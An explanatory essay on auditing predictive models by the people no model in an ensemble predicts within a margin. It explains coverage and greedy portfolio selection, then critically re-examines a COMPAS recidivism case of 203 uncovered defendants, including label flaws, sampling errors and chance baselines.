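# Auditing predictive systems through the people no model in an ensemble predicts well

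## What it means for no model to cover a person

A predictive system estimates an outcome for a person from facts recorded beforehand. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. Developers usually judge a system by its average accuracy over many people, which does not show whom it gets wrong. If a model is right about 80 of 100 people, the other 20 may have nothing in common, or they may all be young and have short records.

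One model's mistakes do not show which people every model would get wrong, because another model of the same quality would make different mistakes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where about equally accurate models make conflicting predictions for the same individuals. This is common in noisy tasks such as predicting recidivism (re-offending), according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million small decision trees for COMPAS, a much-used dataset on criminal defendants in the United States. All the trees came close to the best one on a measure that combined accuracy with simplicity. For about 52% of the people, some trees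 predicted re-offending and others did not, so whether the system was wrong about them depended on which tree a developer picked.

That leaves the people whom every model gets wrong. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) proposed keeping this group and describing its members, so that policymakers could see where prediction fails and where oversight needs more attention. The paper is mostly about ranking chatbots, and the leftover group is a by-product of its method for choosing a few good models from many. The method is simple enough to work by hand, but the leftover group is harder to interpret.

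### Margin, cover and the uncovered group

An ensemble here is a collection of models that all predict the same outcome for the same people. Their predictions are kept separate, although elsewhere in machine learning the word often implies averaging them. The label is the outcome recorded in the data. For a yes/no outcome, the label is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Each model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimated probability.

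The margin, written λ, is the largest gap between score and label that still counts as a good prediction. A model h covers a person with features x and label y if

|h(x) − y| ≤ λ.

If the margin λ is 0.4, a model covers a person who had the outcome (y = 1) when its score is at least 0.6, and a person who did not (y = 0) when its score is at most 0.4. A model whose score is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 does not cover the person in either case. So when the margin is below 0.5, a score on the correct side of 0.5 is not always enough for coverage, and when the margin is above 0.5, a model can cover a person even if its score is on the wrong side.

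The uncovered group consists of the people for whom even the closest score in the ensemble misses the label by more than λ. Coverage is the share of people whom at least one of the chosen models covers. Here are six people and three models:

| Person | Label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Smallest gap | Covered at λ = 0.4 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | models 1 and 3 |
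| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 | model 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | all three |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 | model 2 |
| E | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | none |
| F | 0 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | model 3 |

Only E is uncovered. The column of smallest gaps also shows who is uncovered at any other margin. At λ = 0.3, B, D and E are uncovered, and at λ = 0.6, no one is.

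E also shows how disagreement between models differs from failure to cover. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure disagreement with a conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side for a given person. With a cut-off of one half, all three models predict "no" for E, so E's conflict ratio is zero, the value for perfect agreement, even though no model covers E. Model 2 covers B, whose conflict ratio is one third. An auditor can compute a conflict ratio for a new person whose outcome nobody knows yet, but can identify the uncovered group only after the outcomes are known.

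"Coverage" has another meaning in this literature. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses an ensemble that makes a prediction only when all its members agree, and defines coverage as the probability that a case receives a prediction. By that definition, E is covered even though the prediction is wrong.

### Choosing a small portfolio

An organisation may be able to run several models but not hundreds. Moondra and colleagues therefore look for a portfolio, a small set of models picked from the ensemble to cover as many people as possible. A (λ, ν)-portfolio is a set of models such that, for at least a fraction ν of the people, some model in the set predicts within λ of the person's label. A smaller λ or a larger ν can require more models.

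Finding the smallest such portfolio is a version of the set cover problem in computer science. Each model corresponds to the set of people it covers, and the task is to pick as few sets as possible that together include enough people to meet the target ν. Because the target may not require covering everyone, this version is called partial set cover.

The usual method is greedy. It starts with an empty portfolio and repeatedly adds the model that covers the most people not yet covered, stopping when coverage reaches ν or no remaining model adds anyone. In the example, models 2 and 3 cover three people each and model 1 covers two. Suppose the method breaks the tie by choosing model 2, which covers B, C and D. It then adds model 3, which would add A and F, while model 1 would add only A. Breaking the tie the other way gives the same pair. The two models cover five of the six people, and the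 method stops there because model 1 doesn't cover E either.

The greedy method can pick more models than necessary, but if the smallest possible portfolio has k* models, the greedy one has at most k* times a factor that grows with the logarithm of νn, the number of people to cover. This factor grows slowly, since the natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7 and that of a million is about 14. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor for set cover in general. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proved that guaranteeing a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0.

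Moondra and colleagues give two alternatives. The first is an integer program that assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each model and each person. It finds the smallest portfolio exactly, but the computing time can become extremely long. The second uses the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of models is by the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. For full coverage and a class of dimension d, an efficient algorithm finds a portfolio of size at most on the order of dk* ln(dk*), regardless of the number of people.

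The methods were tested on 89,193 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The "models" were 389 rankings of chatbots, most fitted to votes in one language or on one kind of task. A ranking covered a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability of winning. At one margin, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while a single global ranking covered 21%. At λ = 0.5, the integer program reached 95% coverage with four rankings, while the greedy method needed five.

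Finding the uncovered group requires only taking each person's smallest gap, as in the table, and listing everyone whose smallest gap is above λ. A portfolio that stops early can miss people whom another model in the ensemble covers. For example, a greedy run with a target of 50% would stop after model 2 and leave A, E and F without coverage from the portfolio, although another model covers both A and F.

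### The steps of an audit

An audit built on this idea has five steps: build the ensemble, choose the margin, list the people no model covers, profile them, and investigate. A cancer-treatment benchmark from August 2026 took a similar approach, with questions in place of people. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 treatment decisions. The best single model answered 34.2% correctly. When models were added by greedy selection, the share that at least one model answered correctly rose to 45.3% with two models, 50.7% with three, and 57.9% with all nine. No model correctly answered the remaining 845 questions (42.1%).

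The number of uncovered questions depended heavily on the choice of margin. Of the 1,586 questions drawn from treatment guidelines, 567 had no fully correct answer from any model. The scoring program also gave partial credit, and only nine questions had a plainly incorrect answer from every model, so counting partial credit as cover would have left just those nine uncovered. The strict margin is defensible in this case, since answers to the unsolved questions averaged only 0.09 on a content scale from 0 to 1. Still, an auditor who reports only one margin gives an incomplete result.

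A profile describes uncovered people by features known before the outcome, such as a defendant's age or number of prior arrests. The aim is to find a blind spot, meaning a kind of person, identifiable in advance, for whom the models are wrong more often, or by more than their scores imply. This requires comparing failure rates, because raw counts mislead. Of the 845 unsolved questions, 200 required a model to choose between parallel treatment options, and 105 required moving the patient to another section of the guideline. But there were far more parallel-option questions to begin with. The models collectively failed on 21.7% of them, compared with 77.2% of the questions about moving the patient, so a blind spot may lie in the second kind.

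The last step is to find out why no model predicts these people well. One possible reason is a wrong label, which would make a good prediction look bad. Zhang and colleagues had two oncologists re-examine the reference answers to 80 of the unsolved questions, and both judged the answer wrong in only two. This is good evidence that the labels are right for the guideline questions but weak evidence for the rest, because published case reports supplied 278 of the 845 questions but only three of the 80. The "correct" answer to a case-report question was the treatment the patient had received, and case reports favour unusual treatments.

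Investigators also need to check whether anyone uses the models in the ensemble. If they are the only models available to a person, being uncovered can amount to systemic failure, meaning that every system the person could have used misclassifies or rejects them. But most ensembles in research papers consist of models that no court or hospital has used.

### Which models to admit

Which people are uncovered depends on the ensemble. For example, an ensemble could contain one model that gives everyone a score of 0 and another that gives everyone a score of 1. The first covers everyone who did not have the outcome and the second covers everyone who did, so together they reach 100% coverage at any margin, even λ = 0, without using any information about the people they score. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge more generally that, with a rich enough class of models, one can always find a model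 for each person that happens to give that person's label.

Adding a model can shrink the uncovered group but never enlarge it, so high coverage is easy to achieve. This probably explains part of the Arena result. At λ = 0.05, a greedy portfolio of seven rankings covered 95% of the votes, and one of the seven came from prompts in Latin. It is hard to believe that these rankings give 95% certainty about what nearly all voters want, because confident rankings that contradict one another will cover most votes whichever way the votes go.

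An obvious remedy is to admit only models whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best model's, as Frohnapfel and colleagues do. In one of their experiments, on predicting employment from census survey data, the best decision tree was right 77.6% of the time and ε was 0.1, so a model needed an accuracy of at least 67.6%. The two constant models, which give everyone the same prediction, cannot both qualify when the minimum is above 50%, because their accuracies add up to 100%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that the right ε depends on the application.

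Even with a sensible ε, adding enough models can cover nearly everyone by luck. Suppose a model is right about 800 people in 1,000, and someone makes variants of it by flipping a random 5% of its yes/no answers. Each variant is still about 77% accurate, so it would pass, and it corrects about ten of the 200 wrong answers. A hundred variants would leave only about one of the 200 people uncovered, even though the random flips add no knowledge about anyone. An audit therefore needs to set the number of models in advance, as well as their required quality, ideally before anyone sees who is left uncovered.

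An ensemble can also be too uniform. Frohnapfel and colleagues built artificial data in which half the points lay in a region with evenly mixed labels, where good models should disagree. Decision trees with varied settings but identical training data made similar predictions even there. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data, came far closer to the expected disagreement. An ensemble of near-copies will leave people uncovered because of quirks in one training set, which is the problem that using many models was meant to solve.

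### Irreducible error and calibration

Some errors would remain no matter which models one admitted on merit. Any given model assigns the same score to two people with identical recorded features. If one of them has the outcome and the other does not, that model cannot cover both at λ = 0.4. The irreducible error is the error of the best possible model given the available features. It is irreducible only relative to those features, so recording another relevant fact about each person may lower it.

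The best a model can do within that limit is to get the frequencies right. A model is calibrated if its scores match those frequencies, so that about 30% of the people it scores at 0.3 have the outcome. Calibration is a property of groups, and Frohnapfel and colleagues note that different calibrated models may still conflict over individuals. Suppose 100 people include 30 with the outcome, 5 among the 50 older people and 25 among the 50 younger ones. A model that scores everyone at 0.3 is calibrated. A model that scores the older people at 0.1 and the younger at 0.5 is also calibrated, and it is better informed, with a mean squared error of 0.17 against 0.21.

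Yet at λ = 0.4 the cruder model covers 70 people and the better one only 45, because a score of 0.5 covers nobody. Neither model covers the 30 people who had the outcome, although each model's scores match the frequencies exactly.

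## Recidivism data: the 203 defendants no model covered

In the last example, the uncovered people were exactly those who had the outcome. The same thing happened when Moondra and colleagues tried their method on 1,235 criminal defendants. For 203 of them, no model's prediction came within 0.4 of the label, and the records list all 203 as re-offending. Moondra and colleagues call this group a blind spot. They offer the study only as a brief illustration of the method, but their tables are detailed enough for a reader to recount the results.

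### The data and the 61 models

COMPAS refers to both a commercial risk score and the dataset that journalists built to test it. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, collected the data from Broward County, Florida, and described its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Defendants booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the COMPAS software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. The reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and looked up their criminal records through 1 April 2016. They counted people as recidivists if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

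The reporters concluded that the score was biased. Among people who did not re-offend, it had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, defended it using other measures. Barenstein (2019) writes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the dispute helped make this perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

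Moondra and colleagues trained 61 models to predict re-offending within two years. One of them minimises cross-entropy alone. This is a standard measure of error that charges a model −ln p for giving probability p to what actually happened, so a model pays 0.11 if it gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. The other 60 minimise cross-entropy plus μ times a penalty called the equalized odds gap:

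EO gap = (highest TPR − lowest TPR) + (highest FPR − lowest FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of re-offenders whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-re-offenders whom it flags. The highest and lowest values are taken across groups, defined by sex for 30 of the models and by race for the other 30. In each set of 30, the weight μ runs from 10 to 300 in steps of 10.

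These weights are large. ProPublica's figures for the COMPAS score give true positive rates of 72% for black defendants and 52% for white defendants. Combined with the false positive rates above, these make a gap of about 0.41, which would add 4.1 to the loss at the smallest weight. Scoring everyone at 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of only 0.69 per person, with no gap. Training therefore pushes all 60 models towards nearly equal error rates first, and improves accuracy only within that limit. Moondra and colleagues set no minimum accuracy for admission to the ensemble.

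### Coverage at different margins

At λ = 0.45, a greedy portfolio of four models covers 90% of the defendants. At λ = 0.4, the greedy method stops at 83.56% because no other model in the ensemble covers any of the remaining defendants. At wider margins, full coverage is possible with eight models at λ = 0.5, three at 0.6, two at 0.7 and one at 0.8. Full coverage at 0.8 is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that keeps all its scores between 0.2 and 0.8 covers everyone at that margin, whatever they go on to do.

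The uncovered group has 203 members at λ = 0.4 and none at λ = 0.5. Since all 203 re-offended, the highest score each of them received must have been at least 0.5 but less than 0.6. At least one model therefore put each person on the correct side of one half, and an auditor who checked only for that would have found no uncovered group.

The numbers 203 and 1,235 come from recounting a table in which Moondra and colleagues assign defendants to models. They agree with the published coverage, since the remaining 1,032 people are 83.56% of 1,235. Those 1,032 people are split very unevenly among 14 models. One model, trained with a sex penalty of weight 110, covers 660 of them. Six models cover only one or two people each, ten in all.

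Moondra and colleagues write that the models "appear to specialize in different subsets of individuals". That may be true of the few models that serve large numbers, but it is much harder to believe of the models with race penalties of weight 140 and 150, which serve one man each. Small accidental differences between nearly identical models would produce the same pattern.

### Who the 203 were

According to Moondra and colleagues, the uncovered people were mostly under 45 with few prior offences, and came from all race and sex groups. Their table also gives the number uncovered in each group, but its column headings appear to be out of order. As printed, the headings alternate between women and men, and the column for women of "other" races adds up to 341. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a software library that audits models for bias, shows only 144 such women among all 6,172 defendants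 in the filtered version of the data.

A separate table in the paper lists the uncovered women one by one: 13 African-American, 10 Caucasian and 5 of other races. Those are the first three numbers in the row for people with no model. The columns therefore seem to run through the three groups of women and then the three groups of men. On that reading, each column total is close to a fifth of the corresponding group in the filtered data. The grand total of 1,235 is also a fifth of 6,172, rounded up, which suggests that Moondra and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the defendants and scored the rest. The recount with the headings reordered is as follows:

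| Group | A fifth of the group in the filtered data | People in the study | Uncovered | Share uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 110 | 116 | 13 | 11.2% |
| Caucasian women | 96 | 86 | 10 | 11.6% |
| Other women | 29 | 31 | 5 | 16.1% |
| African-American men | 525 | 525 | 94 | 17.9% |
| Caucasian men | 324 | 341 | 57 | 16.7% |
| Other men | 150 | 136 | 24 | 17.6% |
| All | 1,234 | 1,235 | 203 | 16.4% |

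The size of the racial difference depends on the order of the headings. With the printed headings, 11.6% of African-American men and 17.9% of Caucasian men would be uncovered, a sizeable difference. With the headings reordered, the rates are 17.9% and 16.7%, which is hardly a difference in groups of this size.

The difference is clearer between the sexes, with 12.0% of women and 17.5% of men uncovered. This doesn't mean that the models worked better for women, because only re-offenders are in the uncovered group and women re-offend less often than men. A smaller share of women would be uncovered even if the models missed re-offending women and men equally often.

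The 28 uncovered women were between 20 and 53 years old. Eleven were under 25, and only one was over 45. Eleven had no prior offences, five had one, six had two, and none had more than five. Twenty were charged with a felony. A model that follows the frequencies rarely gives such women high scores. In QuantEcon's *Case Study*, a teaching example built on the same data, no listed group of women by age and race had a recorded re-offending rate above 45%, well below the 0.6 score a model needs to cover a re-offender.

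Part of this profile reflects who was in the data. By Responsibly's count, about 79% of the defendants in the filtered data were 45 or younger, so almost any group drawn from it would be mostly in that age range. Defendants under 25 are a better candidate for a blind spot because they make up 39% of the uncovered women but 22% of all defendants, although that 39% is a small sample of 11 people.

The profile lacks failure rates by age or number of priors because Moondra and colleagues do not report coverage for those groups. They list individual records only for the women. For the 175 uncovered men, who make up 86% of the group, the only information about ages and records is the general description.

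### A false positive rate of zero

Moondra and colleagues report a second result that appears to favour portfolios. Their unpenalised model wrongly flags 21.6% of the people who did not re-offend. For portfolios with full coverage, the rate is 10.3% at λ = 0.8, 9.4% at 0.7 and 7.4% at 0.6, and it drops to zero with the largest portfolio. The researchers infer that a more diverse set of models captures differences between individuals and so predicts more precisely.

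However, the zero results from how the method scores people. It assigns each person to a model in the portfolio that came close to that person's label, so the label determines which model's score is used. Someone who did not re-offend gets a low score if any model in the portfolio gave one. Person F in the earlier table of six people had scores of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30 and did not re-offend, so the method uses model 3's score of 0.30. If F had re-offended, the method would have used model 1's score of 0.70, and F would still have counted as a correct prediction.

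At λ = 0.4, covering a non-re-offender means that some model gave them a score of 0.4 or less, which is not a false positive. The uncovered defendants all re-offended, so they cannot be false positives either. The false positive rate must therefore be zero. Moondra and colleagues report the zero rate at a margin of 0.4, although full coverage is impossible there and first appears in their results at 0.5. The argument works at both margins. The pair of constant models described earlier would also have a false positive rate of zero, and would miss no re-offenders.

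A court has no label for a new defendant, so it would have up to 14 scores and no rule for choosing between them. A usable version of the portfolio would need a rule that uses facts known in advance, such as age and criminal record, to pick a model. That rule would need to be tested on defendants not used to build it. The false positive rate of such a system could be anywhere from zero to worse than the single best model's.

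Only the comparison at λ = 0.8 avoids this problem, because the portfolio there contains one model and the label can't be used to choose between models. That model's false positive rate is 10.3%, less than half the unpenalised model's. But any model can lower its false positive rate by flagging fewer people, and a model that flags nobody has a rate of zero. Moondra and colleagues do not report the share of re-offenders each model missed, and without it the lower rate is not evidence of better prediction.

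### The models in the study and the score in the courts

Moondra and colleagues built all 61 models themselves, years after Broward County's courts had dealt with these defendants, so being one of the 203 had no consequences for anyone. The study did not audit the COMPAS score.

The two kinds of model also use different information. COMPAS uses a survey of more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from administrative records, as Barenstein notes. The features that Moondra and colleagues list for the uncovered women are age, sex, race, juvenile record, number of priors, type of charge, days between arrest and screening, and length of stay in jail. The survey answers might make it easier to predict reoffending for someone whom no model predicts well from those features.

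Length of stay raises a different problem because in 69% of cases, defendants took the survey on the day they were jailed or the day after, when nobody knew how long they would stay. The county used the score mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial, and that decision affects the length of stay. If the 61 models used this feature, as the list suggests, they used information that a court would not have had when it needed the score.

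The profile of the 203 may not carry over to COMPAS. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score, and that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for prior crimes, later offending, race and sex. Some young re-offenders with short records may therefore have scored high on COMPAS and low on the 61 models.

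COMPAS rated 1,216 of the 3,251 re-offenders (37.4%) as low risk. Moondra and colleagues do not check whether their uncovered defendants are among them, although the public data include COMPAS scores and the comparison would be easy. To apply a margin to COMPAS, an auditor would first have to convert its ten ranks into probabilities, since a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of re-offending.

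### Arrests in place of offences

The label in this dataset records an arrest, and nobody observes re-offending itself. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the gap between offending and arrest varies with race, because policing differs from place to place and arrests are subject to other biases. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Knowing that a defendant lives there correctly raises the forecast of another arrest, but wrongly suggests a higher chance of another crime.

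Police arrested all 203 uncovered defendants again, and every model had scored them below 0.6. A defendant who had the same scores and committed the same offence but was never caught has a label of 0, and the audit counts that person as well predicted if any model scored them at 0.4 or below. The group can therefore show only the re-offenders who came to the attention of the police, and a change in policing would change who is in it even if nobody's behaviour changed.

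The present label gives a new misdemeanour the same weight as a robbery, so some of the 203 may have done little that a court would want to predict. Restricting the label to violent crime would help with this, but there is much less data on violent re-arrests. In ProPublica's samples, 652 defendants re-offended violently, compared with 2,809 who re-offended in any way. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence that arrest rates for violent crime vary with the offender's race. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses re-arrest only to illustrate a statistical test, and explicitly does not recommend building predictive models on it.

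Some labels are also wrong because the reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and misspelt names and mistyped dates led to false matches. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. At that rate, about 46 of the 1,235 defendants in the study would have a faulty match. A false match can attach a stranger's arrest to someone who never re-offended. If that person had a short record and low scores, they would be counted among the uncovered defendants.

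### Errors in the two-year sample

The data also include re-offenders who should have been left out. The reporters wanted to study people they could follow for two years. Their records ended on 1 April 2016, so these people had to have been screened by 1 April 2014. However, the reporters applied that cut-off only to people who had not re-offended. Barenstein found 998 re-offenders in the two-year file who were screened after the cut-off, 30.7% of all its two-year re-offenders. Without them, the re-offending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

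These 998 people did re-offend, so their labels are correct, but they should not have been in the sample without the non-re-offenders screened in the same months. Including them does not change the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not re-offend. It barely changes the false negative rate, because their COMPAS scores were much like those of the other re-offenders. Barenstein thinks the practical importance of the mistake may be limited.

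The error matters more for an audit that relies on a fixed margin, because models trained on the file learn the inflated re-offending rates. People whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk re-offended in 61% of cases in the original file and 52% after the correction, so the group's average falls from above to below the 0.6 needed to cover a re-offender at λ = 0.4. The filtered data have a re-offending rate of 45.5%, so they evidently still contain the error. If the error accounts for the same share of the 203 as of the other re-offenders, roughly 60 of them were in the study only because of it. A corrected sample would contain fewer re-offenders, but models trained on it would give lower scores and would probably leave a larger share of those re-offenders uncovered.

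The two-year limit also gives different labels to people who behaved almost alike. Barenstein counted 220 people in the file who re-offended after more than two years, all labelled 0. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) avoids this cutoff by studying the time until re-arrest. It follows each defendant from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. It treats the last two as censored, meaning that the outcome is unknown from then on. In this version of the data, 2,410 of 8,690 defendants were re-arrested and the other 6,280 were censored. Under a yes/no label, many of those censored would count as non-re-offenders.

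Release decisions shape the labels too. Bao and colleagues point out that people in detention have no opportunity to be re-arrested, so the data show outcomes only for the people judges released. Nobody can tell from these records whether the models would have covered the people judges detained.

Because of such faults, Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic real-world example for a new fairness method, which is close to how Moondra and colleagues use it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, passes on similar advice, though it credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. For papers that only need a demonstration, Bao and colleagues propose a well-designed simulation instead. In a simulation, the researcher sets every person's true risk, so they can count how many of the uncovered people a perfect model would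 also have missed.

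## How much of the result chance alone would produce

In simple cases, an auditor can make the same count on paper. The auditor needs the highest and lowest scores the ensemble gives each person, and that person's true risk, which is the share of people with the same recorded features who go on to have the outcome. Moondra and colleagues don't make this calculation for the defendants or the chatbot votes. It matters for both, because chance can leave many defendants uncovered when no model is at fault, and rankings that contain no information can cover nearly every chatbot vote by chance.

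### The expected uncovered share

Take a person with true risk p. The outcome happens with probability p, and the person is then uncovered if even the highest score is below 1 − λ. With probability 1 − p it does not happen, and the person is then uncovered if even the lowest score is above λ. The chance of ending up uncovered is therefore

p · 1[highest score < 1 − λ] + (1 − p) · 1[lowest score > λ]

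where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The expected uncovered share of a group is the average of this quantity over its members. The formula assumes that a person's own label had no influence on that person's scores, which is true if developers train the models on other people. At λ = 0.4, it gives four cases:

| Highest score | Lowest score | Chance of being uncovered |
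|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.4 or lower | p (only if the outcome happens) |
| 0.6 or higher | Above 0.4 | 1 − p (only if it does not happen) |
| Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 | 1 (whatever happens) |
| 0.6 or higher | 0.4 or lower | 0 (whatever happens) |

In the earlier example, every model scored 100 people at 0.3, and 30 of them were uncovered. If 0.3 is also their true risk, the formula gives that same number, and there is no fault to find. If their true risk were 0.5 and the scores were still 0.3, about 50 people would be uncovered, and the extra 20 would be the blind spot.

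Nobody could say which 20 of the 50 they were, because all 50 had the same scores and the same outcome. The blind spot includes all 100 people, and an auditor can detect it only by also counting those who did not have the outcome. The number of uncovered people also varies by chance. If the true risk is 0.3, it falls between 21 and 39 about 19 times in 20, so 50 uncovered people would be strong evidence of a blind spot and 35 would not.

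People whose scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 are uncovered whatever their outcome, so an auditor can list them before any outcome is known. If about half of them turn out to have the outcome, their scores were right and the models lacked information. People with one score of 0.4 or lower and another of 0.6 or higher are never uncovered, so an audit would count them as well predicted even though the models contradict each other about them.

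In practice nobody knows the true risk, so an auditor has to use the score of a model that seems calibrated and check whether the number of people no model predicts well is higher than that score implies.

### What the formula implies for the 203 defendants

Every non-re-offender in the COMPAS study had at least one score of 0.4 or less, so the uncovered group could contain only re-offenders. Moondra and colleagues' list of the group's characteristics includes the fact that every member re-offended, but this mostly reflects how low some of the ensemble's scores were.

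All 203 uncovered defendants re-offended, which suggests that few of them would have been uncovered if they had not. Suppose ten defendants would have been uncovered either way because all their scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. If each had a true risk of at most 0.6, the chance that all ten re-offended would be less than 1%.

The low scores may have come largely from one model, the one with a sex penalty of weight 110. It covers 660 people, and about 673 of the 1,235 defendants did not re-offend if the study's sample had the 45.5% re-offending rate of the filtered data. The other 13 models in the portfolio cover 372 people, close to the roughly 359 re-offenders who were not in the uncovered group. The low-scoring model therefore seems to have covered the non-re-offenders, and the others the re-offenders.

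This is only an inference, because the paper shows which model each person was assigned to but not the scores. The model probably covered some re-offenders as well. With the table's headings reordered as before, it covers 54.5% of the women and 53.2% of the men. Women re-offend less often, so a model that covered only non-re-offenders should have covered a clearly larger share of women.

Whether the 203 re-offenders contain a blind spot depends on how many non-re-offenders also had a highest score below 0.6, which the paper does not report. If all 673 did, then 203 of the 876 people with such scores re-offended, or 23%, and low scores for them would have been about right. If fewer than about 135 did, then more than 60% of the group re-offended, and every model underestimated the group, since none gave anyone in it a score as high as 0.6.

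The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the other results. The unpenalised model wrongly flags 21.6% of non-re-offenders, so it must have scored about 530 of them below its cut-off, presumably 0.5. For the second possibility to hold, other models would have had to give nearly 400 of those people a score of 0.6 or more. A milder blind spot, such as a true risk of 45% where the models average 35%, remains possible.

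In another ensemble, the opposite kind of person can be the one no model predicts well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* studies RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The researchers trained 78 new models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. The models predicted whether each person would return to prison under a new sentence within five years, and 29% did. The models agreed unanimously on nearly 70% of the cases, and their errors largely overlapped.

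One policy in the study flags a person only if all 78 models do. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who stayed out of prison, so every model was wrong about some 370 people. It also correctly flagged 68.9% of those who returned, or about 375 people. About half of the people whom all the models flagged therefore went back to prison. When a group's true risk is one half, any unanimous yes/no prediction will be wrong for about half of its members, so the 370 errors need not mean that the models have a large blind spot for people who would not return.

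### Judging predictions by cases chosen afterwards

Judging forecasts only on cases picked by their outcome creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, the forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point to the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not having warned the public, though the scientists later won their appeal.

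A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how much selecting cases by their outcome can distort a comparison of forecasters. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. A perfect forecaster, who knows the predictable part exactly, misses by 0.64 on average. A second forecaster adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast and misses by 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the perfect forecaster misses by 1.35 and the second by only 1.16. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead, which avoids the problem.

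The 203 defendants are this kind of selection, since all of them re-offended and none had a high score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that evaluators who select cases this way may wrongly conclude that calibrated forecasts have little value, and that forecasters who expect this have a reason to exaggerate. A developer could easily exaggerate here by adding a model that scores everyone at 0.6. That model would cover every re-offender, and the ensemble already covers everyone who did not re-offend, so the uncovered group would disappear without anyone having learned anything about the defendants.

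The same choice changes what an audit of the real COMPAS scores finds. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) converted each score into the re-offending rate of the people who had it, then searched for groups with biased predictions. It found a highly significant bias against Black defendants, especially Black men, when it compared people with the same outcome, but no significant racial bias when it compared people with the same prediction.

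*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) provides much of the explanation. Re-offending rates vary widely between demographic groups in the COMPAS data, and that alone makes the groups' false positive and true positive rates differ. A high false positive rate matters a great deal to the people it affects, but it does not show that the scores are wrong, and an audit for blind spots looks for wrong scores.

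### Testing everyone who fits the profile

To correct for this, the auditor turns the profile into a rule, such as "under 25 with at most one prior offence", and applies it to everyone in the data, whether covered or not. The auditor then compares the average predicted risk of the people who match the rule with the share of them who had the outcome. If the two agree, the group has about as many uncovered members as chance would produce. If the observed share is clearly higher or lower, the group is a blind spot.

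Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, made this comparison for the COMPAS score, using the same 6,172 defendants from which the 1,235 seem to come. They first converted the ten ranks into probabilities with a logistic regression. A search for groups whose observed rates departed from these predictions found that the number of prior offences mattered most. They then added prior offences to the regression and searched again, which turned up two more groups:

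| Group | People | Average predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| Men under 25 (after adding priors) | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women with a misdemeanour charge and a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (after adding priors) | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The profile of the 203 was "young, with few prior offences". COMPAS's own scores underestimated the risk of young men, so youth may mark a real blind spot, but they overestimated the risk of people with no prior offences. A policymaker who took the profile to mean that such people are more dangerous than they look would have raised scores that were already too high.

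These results do not apply directly to the 61 models, which use age and prior offences as features and may have neither fault. Making the same comparison for them needs only their scores and the labels.

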